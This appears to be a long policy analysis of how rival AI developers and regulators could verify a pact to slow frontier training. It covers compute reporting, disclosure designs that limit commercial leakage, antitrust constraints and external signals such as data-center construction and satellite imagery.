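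Confidentiality rules mainly protect the company that files a report, so the company can usually agree to its disclosure. Developers that made a pact could each authorize an agency to answer the same question about all of them, without showing one another their reports. The agency would probably still want explicit legal authority. A mistaken official statement about Anthropic's training could move its share price and provoke a rival to speed up.

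### Would rivals believe it?

Developers already notify the AI Office and keep documentation it can request, so a pact that used these records would need fewer new institutions than one that relied on a network of power meters or on-site inspectors. Compute is also relatively well suited to reporting. Epoch AI notes that developers roughly allocate it before training begins, that others can audit it afterward, and that it is comparable between companies, although companies would first have to agree on what to count. Heim and Koessler add that cloud providers could verify a figure without revealing the developer's methods.

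An official checking a FLOP total also has less room for bias than one judging how dangerous a model is. Lifland and colleagues prefer limits based on assessed risk as a long-term goal, but they admit that subjective assessments are more vulnerable to government malice or incompetence.

A developer that gives the AI Office incorrect or misleading information in answer to a formal request can be fined. For a company with €50 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. California's maximum penalty is much weaker at $1 million per violation, about 1% of the rental cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, and both penalties work only if someone discovers the false information.

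Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests that competitors will soon learn very little from bare notices. In April 2025 there were about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning project 165 above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (45 to 148). That implies about 37 new models a year above 10²⁵. If a dozen developers made them all, each would file an average of about three notices a year. Leading developers would probably file more, so a competitor would learn almost nothing from hearing that OpenAI had filed another.

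The forecast counts only released models, so it leaves out large runs that never led to a product. It also assumes that the largest runs will keep growing with the industry's total compute. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP suggests that fewer models exceed that threshold than Kumar and Manning expected, but many of Anthropic's models could still be above 10²⁵.

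A threshold that rises with the largest run would stay selective for longer than a fixed one. Kumar and Manning estimate that a median of 14 to 16 models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. But if regulators set the threshold at a tenth of the largest run and published it, every competitor could multiply it by ten to learn the leader's training compute.

Raising the threshold wouldn't remove the need to check figures. The AI Office's power to request documents applies to the model's developer, so the office could ask Anthropic for its records but could not use that power to make a cloud provider produce its logs of Anthropic's jobs, though it could invite the provider to cooperate. Without those logs, the office would be comparing a developer's filing with the same developer's records, and a dishonest developer could falsify both so that they matched.

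Foreign developers are a larger gap. California's heaviest duties depend on revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with little revenue could avoid them wherever it was based. The EU has no authority over a Chinese model that stays in China. Heim and Koessler mention an early draft of a Chinese AI law that used training compute as one criterion for identifying "critical AI". If China adopted a similar criterion, the two sides could in principle exchange confirmations. For now, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but it doesn't cover ordinary training runs.

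The hardest problem may be that developers don't trust the agency. OpenAI and Anthropic have reason to wonder whether Washington would be impartial about xAI, since the Justice Department sided with the company in the lawsuit over its turbines. A Chinese developer would have far less reason to believe an American agency that said the developer's US rivals were holding back. Even a true statement might not reassure anyone, because the agency would have an obvious motive to say the same thing if it were false.

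The Commission is probably better placed to reassure American companies, since none of the leading developers is European. It has backed an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). If such a body had both American and Chinese staff, each country would have someone inside who could object to a false statement. But the Trump administration opposes international regulation of AI, and developers would be reluctant to give their compute figures to an organization that included a rival government's officials.

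## Disclosure in bands, with delays or as yes-or-no answers

Developers would be less reluctant to report their compute if competitors learned less from the reports. A developer can round its figure, publish it late, pool it with other companies' figures, or let an auditor answer a single question about it. Each option also makes the report less reassuring, so the best choice depends on which secrets the developer most needs to keep.

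### What an exact figure gives away

Suppose a developer announced, on the day a training run ended, that it had used 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, competitors could work out that the run cost about $130 million. That is probably the least valuable thing they would learn, because a listed company already reveals much more about its spending. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with less than a third going to customers. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that compute costs had reached 58% of revenue by the third quarter.

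The date a run ends is more sensitive. After pretraining, a developer needs some months for reinforcement learning and safety tests, so the end of a big run roughly predicts when the model will launch. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, about five months after Epoch AI thinks its training ended. A competitor with that much notice could cut prices, bring forward its own release or sign customers to longer contracts.

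Competitors would also learn how good the developer's methods are. If the new model matched one that a competitor had trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the competitor's researchers would know that a method more than three times as efficient exists and is therefore worth looking for. Even a description of what is missing can leak this kind of information. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing the redacted material.

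Disclosing a figure promptly could also weaken the developer's position with suppliers. A cloud provider that knew a customer needed 100,000 more chips by March could hold out for a higher price. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) complain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic's listing documents give its minimum commitments to its main cloud providers but not what it actually pays each of them. Over two-fifths of Anthropic's revenue comes from Amazon, Google and Microsoft reselling Claude, but the documents don't break this down by company. Strauss and O'Reilly want regulators to demand these figures because they think the secrecy makes the AI market more financially fragile. So investors can reasonably ask for some of the information that a developer would like to hide from competitors.

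### Counting the leak in bits

In information theory, an answer conveys more information the more it narrows the possibilities. An answer that picks out one of N equally likely possibilities conveys log₂(N) bits, so an answer that halves the possibilities conveys one bit.

Suppose a competitor believes that a rival used between 10²⁶ and 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP for training last quarter, a range of 1.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The competitor considers every part of that range equally likely on a logarithmic scale.

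| Report | Possible answers | Information |
|---|---|---|
| A figure in steps of 10% | About 36 | log₂(36) ≈ 5.2 bits |
| Bands half an order of magnitude wide, with edges at 3.2 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ | 3 | log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 bits |
| Yes or no: was it more than 5.6 × 10²⁶? | 2 | 1 bit |

A yes-or-no answer conveys a full bit only if both answers are equally likely. If the competitor was already 95% sure that the rival had stayed under the limit, the answer conveys 0.29 bits on average. The competitor would learn almost nothing from "under" and 4.3 bits from "over". A limit that honest companies rarely approach therefore suits a pact, because the answers reveal little in normal times and a great deal when somebody breaks the limit.

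Bits measure how surprising a disclosure is, not its commercial value. One bit about whether a rival will launch a model before Christmas could be worth more than five bits about the size of last year's run.

Reports reveal more when companies repeat them, because compute grows fairly predictably. Anthropic's compute spending has grown an estimated fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold (You). If training compute also grows fourfold a year, it rises by about 41% a quarter and takes about ten months to cross a half-order band. Most quarterly reports would therefore just repeat the previous one. But in the quarter when the band changes, a competitor learns that the figure is at most 41% above the new band's lower edge, which provides 3.3 bits of information instead of the 1.6 from the band alone. The time between changes also shows roughly how fast the reporting company's training compute is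 growing.

A compute figure published each quarter in 10% steps would show every acceleration and pause, and probably the quarter in which each big run began. A yes-or-no answer on whether compute exceeds a fixed threshold would reveal the rival's size only once, in the quarter when the answer changed. If its compute kept growing, later answers would add nothing.

The yes-or-no design fails if the competitor can choose the thresholds. With five questions, each about the middle of the remaining range, it could narrow a range of 1.5 orders of magnitude to one about 11% wide. The parties would have to fix the question in advance and forbid the auditor to answer any others.

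A yes-or-no question would need careful wording. If it covers only pretraining, a developer could truthfully answer "no" while using a lot of compute for distillation, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes as increasingly important.

### Totals, shares and spot checks

An industry total only partly hides each company's figure. Five developers could give their quarterly training compute to an accountant, who would publish only the total. But each developer could subtract its own figure to get the sum of the other four, and four of them together could calculate the fifth's exactly. Comparing totals from different quarters would reveal more. If Anthropic alone had announced a pause and the total fell by 15% while the others carried on as before, the others could guess how much compute Anthropic's pretraining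 normally took. A total also can't show which company broke a promise.

The meat industry shows how such a scheme can go wrong. Agri Stats collected data from meat processors and sold them back as industry reports. Plaintiffs in lawsuits over chicken prices alleged that the processors could identify the companies in the supposedly anonymous tables. The US Justice Department also sued Agri Stats for allegedly spreading competitively sensitive information, and the two recently settled, according to the American Action Forum (2026).

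A developer can disclose shares of its compute without stating amounts. Anthropic has already published some shares, arguing that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as Wheatley quotes the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that in the week of July 13–20, safety work took about 6% of the compute for AI research and development, and research driven by AI itself took about 12%.

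Anthropic gave no total, but outsiders can estimate one because it spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the quarter that included that week. If 60% of that went to research, the 6% was worth about $28 million a week and the 12% about $55 million. Publishing only a percentage hides the amount only while the total is secret, and a listed company's total mostly isn't. If published every quarter, the percentages would also show compute moving from research to customers, which might mean that a big run had ended or that demand had jumped.

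Random spot checks reveal the least about a company, because the auditor can publish only a "pass". Suppose that after each quarter an auditor picks 20 of the quarter's 2,160 hours at random and examines everything the company's chips did in those hours. A forbidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100-equivalents lasts almost 20 days, so there is a 99% chance that at least one of the chosen hours falls within it. A gigawatt site could finish the same run in 33 hours, and the checks would miss it about three times in four. Spot checks therefore work worst on the companies with the most chips, unless the auditor checks many more hours.

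Arms control has a close precedent for the yes-or-no design. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on equipment to confirm that sealed containers held plutonium from weapons without revealing anything about the weapons' design. The detectors took detailed measurements, but an "information barrier" let inspectors see only whether the contents passed tests such as a minimum mass. The three parties never put the system into routine use, so nobody knows how much it would have leaked.

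The one informal example of a yes-or-no disclosure in AI revealed a fair amount. Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models named no model and gave only an upper limit, but it led Vladimir Nesov to cut two estimates by three-quarters.

### Late figures and prompt answers

A delay protects the launch date and the developer's bargaining position, because by the time the figure appears the model is on sale and the contracts are signed. Anthropic published its July shares on September 17, almost 60 days after the week they described. Delay reduces assurance more than rounding does, because a report that arrives after a run has ended is too late to help anyone stop it.

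The longest time a breach can go unreported is the period each report covers plus the delay before publication. This table compares that time with two runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at 30% utilization, assuming the breach starts at the worst possible moment:

| Reporting schedule | Longest wait | Run on 100,000 H100-equivalents (20 days) | Run on 20,000 H100-equivalents (97 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every two days, published at once | 2 days | 10% done | 2% done |
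| Every two weeks, published at once | 14 days | About 70% done | 14% done |
| Every two weeks, published 30 days later | 44 days | Finished | 45% done |
| Every quarter, published 60 days later | 150 days | Finished | Finished |

Delayed reports can still deter a company from breaking a promise, because one that expects to be exposed may decide that a few weeks' lead isn't worth the fines, the lawsuits and the loss of other companies' restraint. But they work poorly when the promise is shorter than the delay. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by six weeks, so with a 60-day delay, competitors would learn of a breach only after the period of restraint was over.

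Combining a prompt yes-or-no answer with a delayed figure avoids much of this. Every two weeks, the auditor would say whether any run had crossed the agreed limit. The developer would also deposit a digital fingerprint of its job log, a short code calculated from the file that would no longer match if anyone altered a single entry. Six months later, the developer would publish the run's exact training compute, and the auditor would confirm that the figure came from the same log. Competitors would learn of a large run in time to react, and could later check the exact figure against cloud bills, chip deliveries and power records that had emerged since.

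By then the figure would be much less useful to competitors. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take about 4 × 10²⁵ six months later. Delayed disclosure is still risky for a developer that keeps its best models for internal use, because it could reveal to competitors that those models exist.

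The combination also depends on the auditor seeing all of the company's chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates checking that declared work is what the developer says it is from checking that there is no undeclared work. A fingerprint helps only with the first. If a developer ran the forbidden job on rented chips that never appeared in the log, the prompt answer and the delayed figure would be consistent with each other but both wrong.

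Lifland considers verification by an auditor essential and public disclosure only desirable, so a scheme could start by publishing very little. The auditors could be the evaluators embedded at Anthropic, who Amodei says have begun work. They would still need the company's permission, and probably a written agreement on the question they would answer, before telling a competitor anything.

No design can hide everything, because the information that reassures a rival is often commercially useful too. If OpenAI learned that Anthropic had not begun pretraining, it would know that Anthropic was keeping its promise and that Anthropic's next big model was still a few months away.

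### What competition law allows

Competition authorities worry about this kind of information because it can help companies enforce a secret agreement to raise prices or limit production. Each company is tempted to cheat, and the agreement lasts only if the others can notice quickly and retaliate. Recent figures for each company let them do that, while an average of last year's figures doesn't. A pact to slow AI development also depends on detecting cheating, so the reports that best reassure rivals are also the most similar to those a cartel would use to monitor its members.

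American companies used to have a rule of thumb for sharing data. A 1996 policy statement on health care from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and costs. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. Each published statistic had to combine figures from at least five companies, with none accounting for more than 25% of it, and had to keep readers from identifying any one company's figures. One of the antitrust experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) recalled that lawyers in many industries had relied on this statement for nearly three decades.

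The old rule covered prices and costs, not compute, but any similar rule would be awkward to apply to the AI industry. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would only just meet the minimum of five companies, and OpenAI may well exceed the limit of a quarter of their combined compute. A prompt answer about one named company would fail the age and anonymity tests, however little it revealed.

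The agencies have since withdrawn the 1996 statement, and in 2024 they also withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The FTC now acknowledges that the second withdrawal left companies without guidance. According to the National Law Review, the agencies judge each case on general principles. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance on February 23, 2026. They took comments until April 24 on topics that included information sharing (DLA Piper, 2026), and were still working on the guidance in July.

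In its *Comments for the Record*, the think tank American Action Forum asked the agencies to clarify what an intermediary may do with the individual data companies submit and with the totals it shares. An auditor holding several rivals' job logs would need the same clarification.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which remain in force, treat totals and old data as less likely to harm competition, but they set no age at which data count as old. Under the guidelines, exchanging some information, such as plans for future prices or output, can be illegal in itself. Disclosing whether a run has already happened is therefore safer than sharing a schedule of coming runs.

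Limiting the information companies share solves only part of the legal problem, because any agreement to slow down may still be illegal, however carefully they report on it. In September 2026 the EU's antitrust chief argued that competition mitigates AI risk, and a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

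### The 2026 lawsuit and the waiver

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over the alleged agreement. They filed in a federal court in California on behalf of paying subscribers nationwide. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their argument that the companies reached the agreement to slow down largely on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and the other companies' leaders endorsed it. The plaintiffs say that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They also cite the open letter of July as evidence that the companies began coordinating earlier.

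The plaintiffs object to what they call the "shortcut" of replacing individual accountability with "collective restraint". They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

The outcome will probably depend on whether public statements of support amount to an agreement. That looks like a weak point for the plaintiffs, since chief executives can endorse an essay without promising each other anything. Regular exchanges of compute figures among the four companies would be much stronger evidence of an agreement. The suit therefore gives the companies' lawyers a reason to prefer that each company publish its figures on its own initiative or send them to an auditor or government agency.

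Amodei had expected legal trouble, and his essay asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", even if officials took no part in them. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

The companies' request seems to have grown since then. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and an antitrust shield at the same time. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a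 ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, questioned antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most who answered opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but wanted guidance. One said industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that the law lets agencies weigh safety against lost competition, citing a case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's claim that competitive bidding endangered the public.

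These objections apply more to an agreement to slow down than to an arrangement to verify what each company has done. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

Several of the Chamber's experts pointed to the business review letter as an existing route. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. A disclosure scheme would suit this process well, because its designers could specify the question, the auditor, the delay and who receives the answer. One expert asked for prompt replies, and another wished for more confidence in today's agencies. A favorable letter would describe only the department's own intentions, so subscribers could still sue.

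## How early and how precisely each signal dates a run

Until developers adopt a disclosure scheme, a rival has to date their training runs from external signals. A signal's usefulness for this depends on its lead time, which is how long before a run it appears, and its timing resolution, which is how precisely it dates the run's start or end. Few signals have both a long lead time and fine timing resolution.

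### From the first land deal to a release

A company building a training site usually secures land first, then grid power and an air permit, before construction, chip deliveries and the first run. Its staff can use the finished model before customers do.

The table follows three sites through these stages. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* supply most of the dates for Abilene and for New Carlisle, the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic. The dates for Abilene's first building shell and permit application come from Cleanview, which tracks energy and data center projects. The date for the choice of the Indiana site is the weakest because it comes from an article on a jobs website, WhatJobs' *Inside Amazon's Indiana AI Megaproject*.

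| Stage | Colossus 1 (xAI) | Abilene (OpenAI) | New Carlisle (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site chosen | Announced June 5, 2024 | Unknown | Late 2022 |
| Grid power | 150 MW substation planned by July 2024 | 200 MW substation built in 2022, expanded in 2024 | Unknown |
| Land clearing | None (old factory) | May 31, 2024 | February 9, 2024 |
| First roof | Already there | December 2024 | By January 2025 |
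| Air permit application | January 2025 | January 2025 | Unknown for the first buildings |
| First chips | 19 days before training | June 2025 | Unknown |
| First buildings running | About September 2, 2024 | September 26, 2025 | June 23, 2025 |
| First model trained there and released | Grok 3, February 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |

Abilene and New Carlisle each took about 16 months from land clearing to the first working buildings. From site selection, New Carlisle took about 30 months, the top of the 18 to 30 months that the Federation of American Scientists gives for most data centers. A site takes longer to reach full size. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* puts the median time from land clearing to a gigawatt at 24 to 30 months.

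Colossus 1 was far faster. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended stock market filing, gives 122 days for the first cluster and about two years as the benchmark for a new 100-megawatt site. Counting back 122 days from September 2 gives May 3, a month before the public announcement, which gave 89 days' notice. Fortune (2024) reported that xAI had selected the site only in June, so the 122 days may include some earlier planning. According to Nvidia's account, as Glenn Lockwood gives it in his notes on supercomputers, the often-quoted 19 days covers only the last step, from the arrival of the first rack of servers to the start of training.

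Companies tend to count their build times from a late starting point. SpaceX says the first cluster of Colossus 2 took 91 days. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the land clearing to February 28, 2025, and the first working cluster to about October 19, which is 233 days later. According to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025), construction at New Carlisle began in September 2024 and seven buildings were running seven months later. Epoch AI saw cleared land there seven months before construction is said to have begun. A rival that relied on the companies' figures would expect much less warning than free satellite images give.

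The stages also don't always come in the usual order. A developer may apply for an air permit almost two years before a building opens or several months after. Abilene's developer applied a month after the first shell was complete. xAI applied in Memphis about four months after Colossus 1 started up, and in Mississippi almost three months after Colossus 2 did. At New Carlisle, an air permit application filed in May 2026 gives the power capacity of 14 buildings that Epoch AI expects to open in March 2028.

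### Deciding when a building is running

Even a building's startup date is usually an inference. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete, unless cooling or power equipment is still missing. It used this rule to date the startup of the first seven buildings at New Carlisle to June 2025. Amazon's cloud chief confirmed in October that about 500,000 chips were running there. His statement is consistent with the estimate but came too late to show whether the buildings started up in June.

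Epoch AI's estimates for Abilene have been both too high and too low. It had expected the site to reach 600 megawatts on April 1, 2026. On April 22, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational, so Epoch AI moved that date to late May and its date for the last two buildings from July to November. On September 10, Oracle told investors it had delivered six of the eight buildings, but Epoch AI did not raise its published estimate until October 28, according to its *AI data centers updates*. For those seven weeks, the estimate was 509,000 H100-equivalents, a third below the correct figure of 764,000, which was available to anyone who read the transcript of Oracle's call.

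Analysts look for small clues to narrow the date:

- **Parked cars.** In March 2026, fewer cars stood beside Abilene's third and fourth buildings than beside the first two, which suggested to Epoch AI that the newer pair was still starting up. The Federation of American Scientists thinks vehicles show only that staff are probably on site, but Oracle's post in April supported Epoch AI's reading.
- **Snow.** At Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei, China, an image from December 2025 appeared to show snow in the fan holes of some chillers. Warm air would have melted it, so those units were probably off, according to the Epoch AI data that Globaia reproduces.
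- **Heat.** SynMax, which sells monitoring of construction sites, flew a thermal drone over a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, with a reported startup date of October 2025. The cooling units were in place but uniformly cold.

Epoch AI dates the chips at what appears to be the same Vineland campus to April 2026, six months after the reported startup. The thermal survey was therefore probably right, although it is a vendor's own account of a single site.

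### The signals compared

The lead times here end on the date when a site could first host a training run, because the date of the run itself is rarely known.

| Signal | Lead time | Timing resolution | What it dates | How often it can be refreshed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land purchase | Three months to two and a half years | None for a run | Intention to build | Once per site |
| Interconnection request | Months to years, though often public only in regional totals | None for a run | Planned capacity | When the company revises it |
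| Air permit application | From 22 months before to four months after | None for a run | Planned capacity | Once per phase of building |
| Free images of land and roofs | 5 to 16 months | Startup to within a few months | Capacity | About every three days, if skies are clear |
| Paid images of cooling equipment | Six weeks to three months | Startup to within a month or two | Capacity | Usually a few times a year |
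| Thermal images | None | The time between flights or satellite passes | Whether a site is on | Each flight or pass |
| Chip sales | About a quarter | A quarter | Capacity of a whole fleet | Quarterly |
| Fast power meter at the site | None | Minutes, or about a day if the developer disguises the run | Start and end of synchronized training | Continuously |
| Cloud provider's records | Weeks or months for a reservation, none for the run | About a day | Start and end, for a known tenant | Continuously |
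| Developer's own figures | Usually none, since they follow the run | A month, in the best recent case | End of a run, or a finished model | When the developer chooses |
| Notice to the European Commission | Possibly months | Two weeks, for the decision rather than the run | A model that will cross 10²⁵ FLOP | Once per model |

The signals that appear months or years ahead mostly show when computing capacity becomes available, and that capacity can serve customers as well as train a model. A run starts when an engineer submits a job to machines that are already on. The job appears in power readings, the provider's logs and the developer's files, which a rival can see only if the developer consents or later publishes them, or if someone else hands them over.

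The early signals help little in checking a promise about dates. At New Carlisle, for example, Epoch AI estimates that two more buildings started up in October 2026. That estimate is equally consistent with Anthropic beginning its next pretraining run there in November, there in January, or at another site.

The notice to the Commission is a partial exception because it can arrive before a run and concerns one particular model, but it goes to officials rather than competitors.

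### Forecasts that held and forecasts that failed

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast the month in which several sites would reach a gigawatt of total facility power. The table compares three of those forecasts with its later estimates. The last column shows the later figures for IT power multiplied by Epoch AI's usual peak PUE, and for Abilene it uses Epoch AI's figure of 147 megawatts per building.

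| Site | Forecast in November 2025 | When it probably passed 1 gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | Between early February and late March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Between early April and mid-June 2026 |
| Abilene | July 2026 | Between September and early November 2026 |

All three forecasts were roughly one to four months too early. A forecast for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was more accurate. Epoch AI expected the first phase to start up in March 2026, and its next data entry, on April 16, shows the site already running. These results are good for projects of this size, and a rival making the same forecasts would at least have erred by expecting the sites too early, which is the more cautious mistake.

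Forecasts based on what xAI and its suppliers were saying did worse. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cited the analysis firm SemiAnalysis as saying that Colossus 2 could reach a gigawatt three months after its first 200 megawatts, which would have put the gigawatt at about January 2026. That month, Musk announced that the gigawatt cluster had launched and would grow to 1.5 gigawatts by April, according to Komersant's *Musk’s company is the first in the world*. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 239 megawatts of IT power in January and 490 in early April, and now expects it to reach 1.5 gigawatts in February 2027. A competitor that believed Musk in January would have overestimated the site's power about threefold, even after allowing for cooling and other overhead.

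Outsiders have predicted specific models mainly when the developer talked about them. In September 2024, Fortune reported that xAI had built Colossus to train Grok 3. The model came out the following February, a couple of months after Musk had hoped. Predictions of Grok 5 failed. R&D World reported that xAI had planned to launch it at the end of 2025 and that rumors then pointed to the first quarter of 2026. In July 2026 the company, by then called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 instead. The chips for a very large run had been in place for months, so the date a developer installs its chips is a poor guide to when it will release a model.

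Knowing that a site is training models doesn't tell an observer how many runs are under way either. On April 8, 2026, Musk said that seven models were training at once at Colossus 2, some planned with 6 trillion and 10 trillion weights, according to *SpaceXAI Colossus 2 Is Training 7 AI Models at Once* (2026), a blog post by the retailer BASENOR. Epoch AI put the site at 556,000 H100-equivalents that week. An equal split would have given each model about 79,000, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in three weeks at 35% utilization. An observer who assumed that the whole site was training one model would have expected it to reach that total in three days.

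The clearest miss concerns Anthropic's three internal models, the first of them from August, which outsiders learned of only from Kaplan's December post.

### What shortens the warning

The long lead times apply to new sites. A developer that already has a large site running can switch it to a new run without any sign outside, and all the leading developers now have such a site or can rent one. For example, Epoch AI noted no major change at Colossus 1 between February and an overhead image from June 2026, apart from some solar panels, although Anthropic had agreed in the meantime to rent the whole site.

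Small clusters in existing buildings give little warning too. In January 2024, a development authority in Georgia approved a $700 million investment by Musk's company X in AI hardware at a shared data center in Atlanta. Epoch AI tentatively dates the resulting cluster of about 11,500 H100-equivalents to February 2025, because the date comes from a news report. Satellite images since then show no significant change to the building. At 35% utilization, the cluster could pass 10²⁵ FLOP in 15 days.

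The computing capacity of the largest single site doubles about every seven months, so the time that site needs for a given amount of training halves about as often. Colossus 1, the largest site in September 2024, had about 100,000 H100-equivalents and would have needed 17 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at 35% utilization. Colossus 2, with 1.1 million in the summer of 2026, would need 36 hours. Free satellite images come about every three days, so even if they could show a run, one of that size could start and finish between two images.

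Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion campus to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, which would cut the time to about 11 hours. This implies a doubling roughly every ten months, which is slower than the recent trend. The trend may be slowing, or the site that will hold the record in 2028 may not be in the database yet. Either way, a legal duty that begins when a model crosses a threshold will soon, in the worst case, begin on the day the run starts.

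Training runs well beyond current sizes still give the longest warning. Epoch AI has argued that the time from planning a new model to deploying it is growing, because companies that once rented a modest number of chips now have to build data centers and wait for new chip factories. The warning has almost disappeared for runs of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, the sizes at which the legal duties apply.

A developer can also free chips for a new model by shutting down a product, which customers notice. Palazzolo and Efrati's *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model* reported that in March 2026 Altman told staff OpenAI would wind down its video app Sora, which employees had complained was a drag on computing resources. A rival could have guessed from the closure that OpenAI needed compute for something, but it took a leaked memo to connect the closure with a model.

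### From the end of training to release

The same memo gives one of the few dated examples of the gap between training and release in 2026. OpenAI had finished pretraining the model, code-named Spud, and expected to have a "very strong model" in "a few weeks", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. Reinforcement learning and safety tests would have had to fit into those weeks. The gap for GPT-4.5 was probably about five months.

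xAI's gaps look similarly short. Two of the seven models that Musk described as in training on April 8 had 1.5 trillion weights. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the release of Grok 4.5 on July 8, and BASENOR's *xAI's 2T Model* (2026) implies that it was a model of that size. If so, the rest of its training, the tests and any period of internal use together took no more than three months. Musk then said that initial training of a successor with 2 trillion weights would finish in the last days of July, and BASENOR gave August as the planned release.

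Anthropic seems to keep some models internal for longer. By December 4, its August model was between 95 and 125 days old, depending on its exact date, and Kaplan's post still listed it as internal. Anthropic hadn't published when its staff began using the model. The 14-day wait the company promised could have passed at least six times by December 4. A rival watching only for releases would have had no reason to ask about the model.
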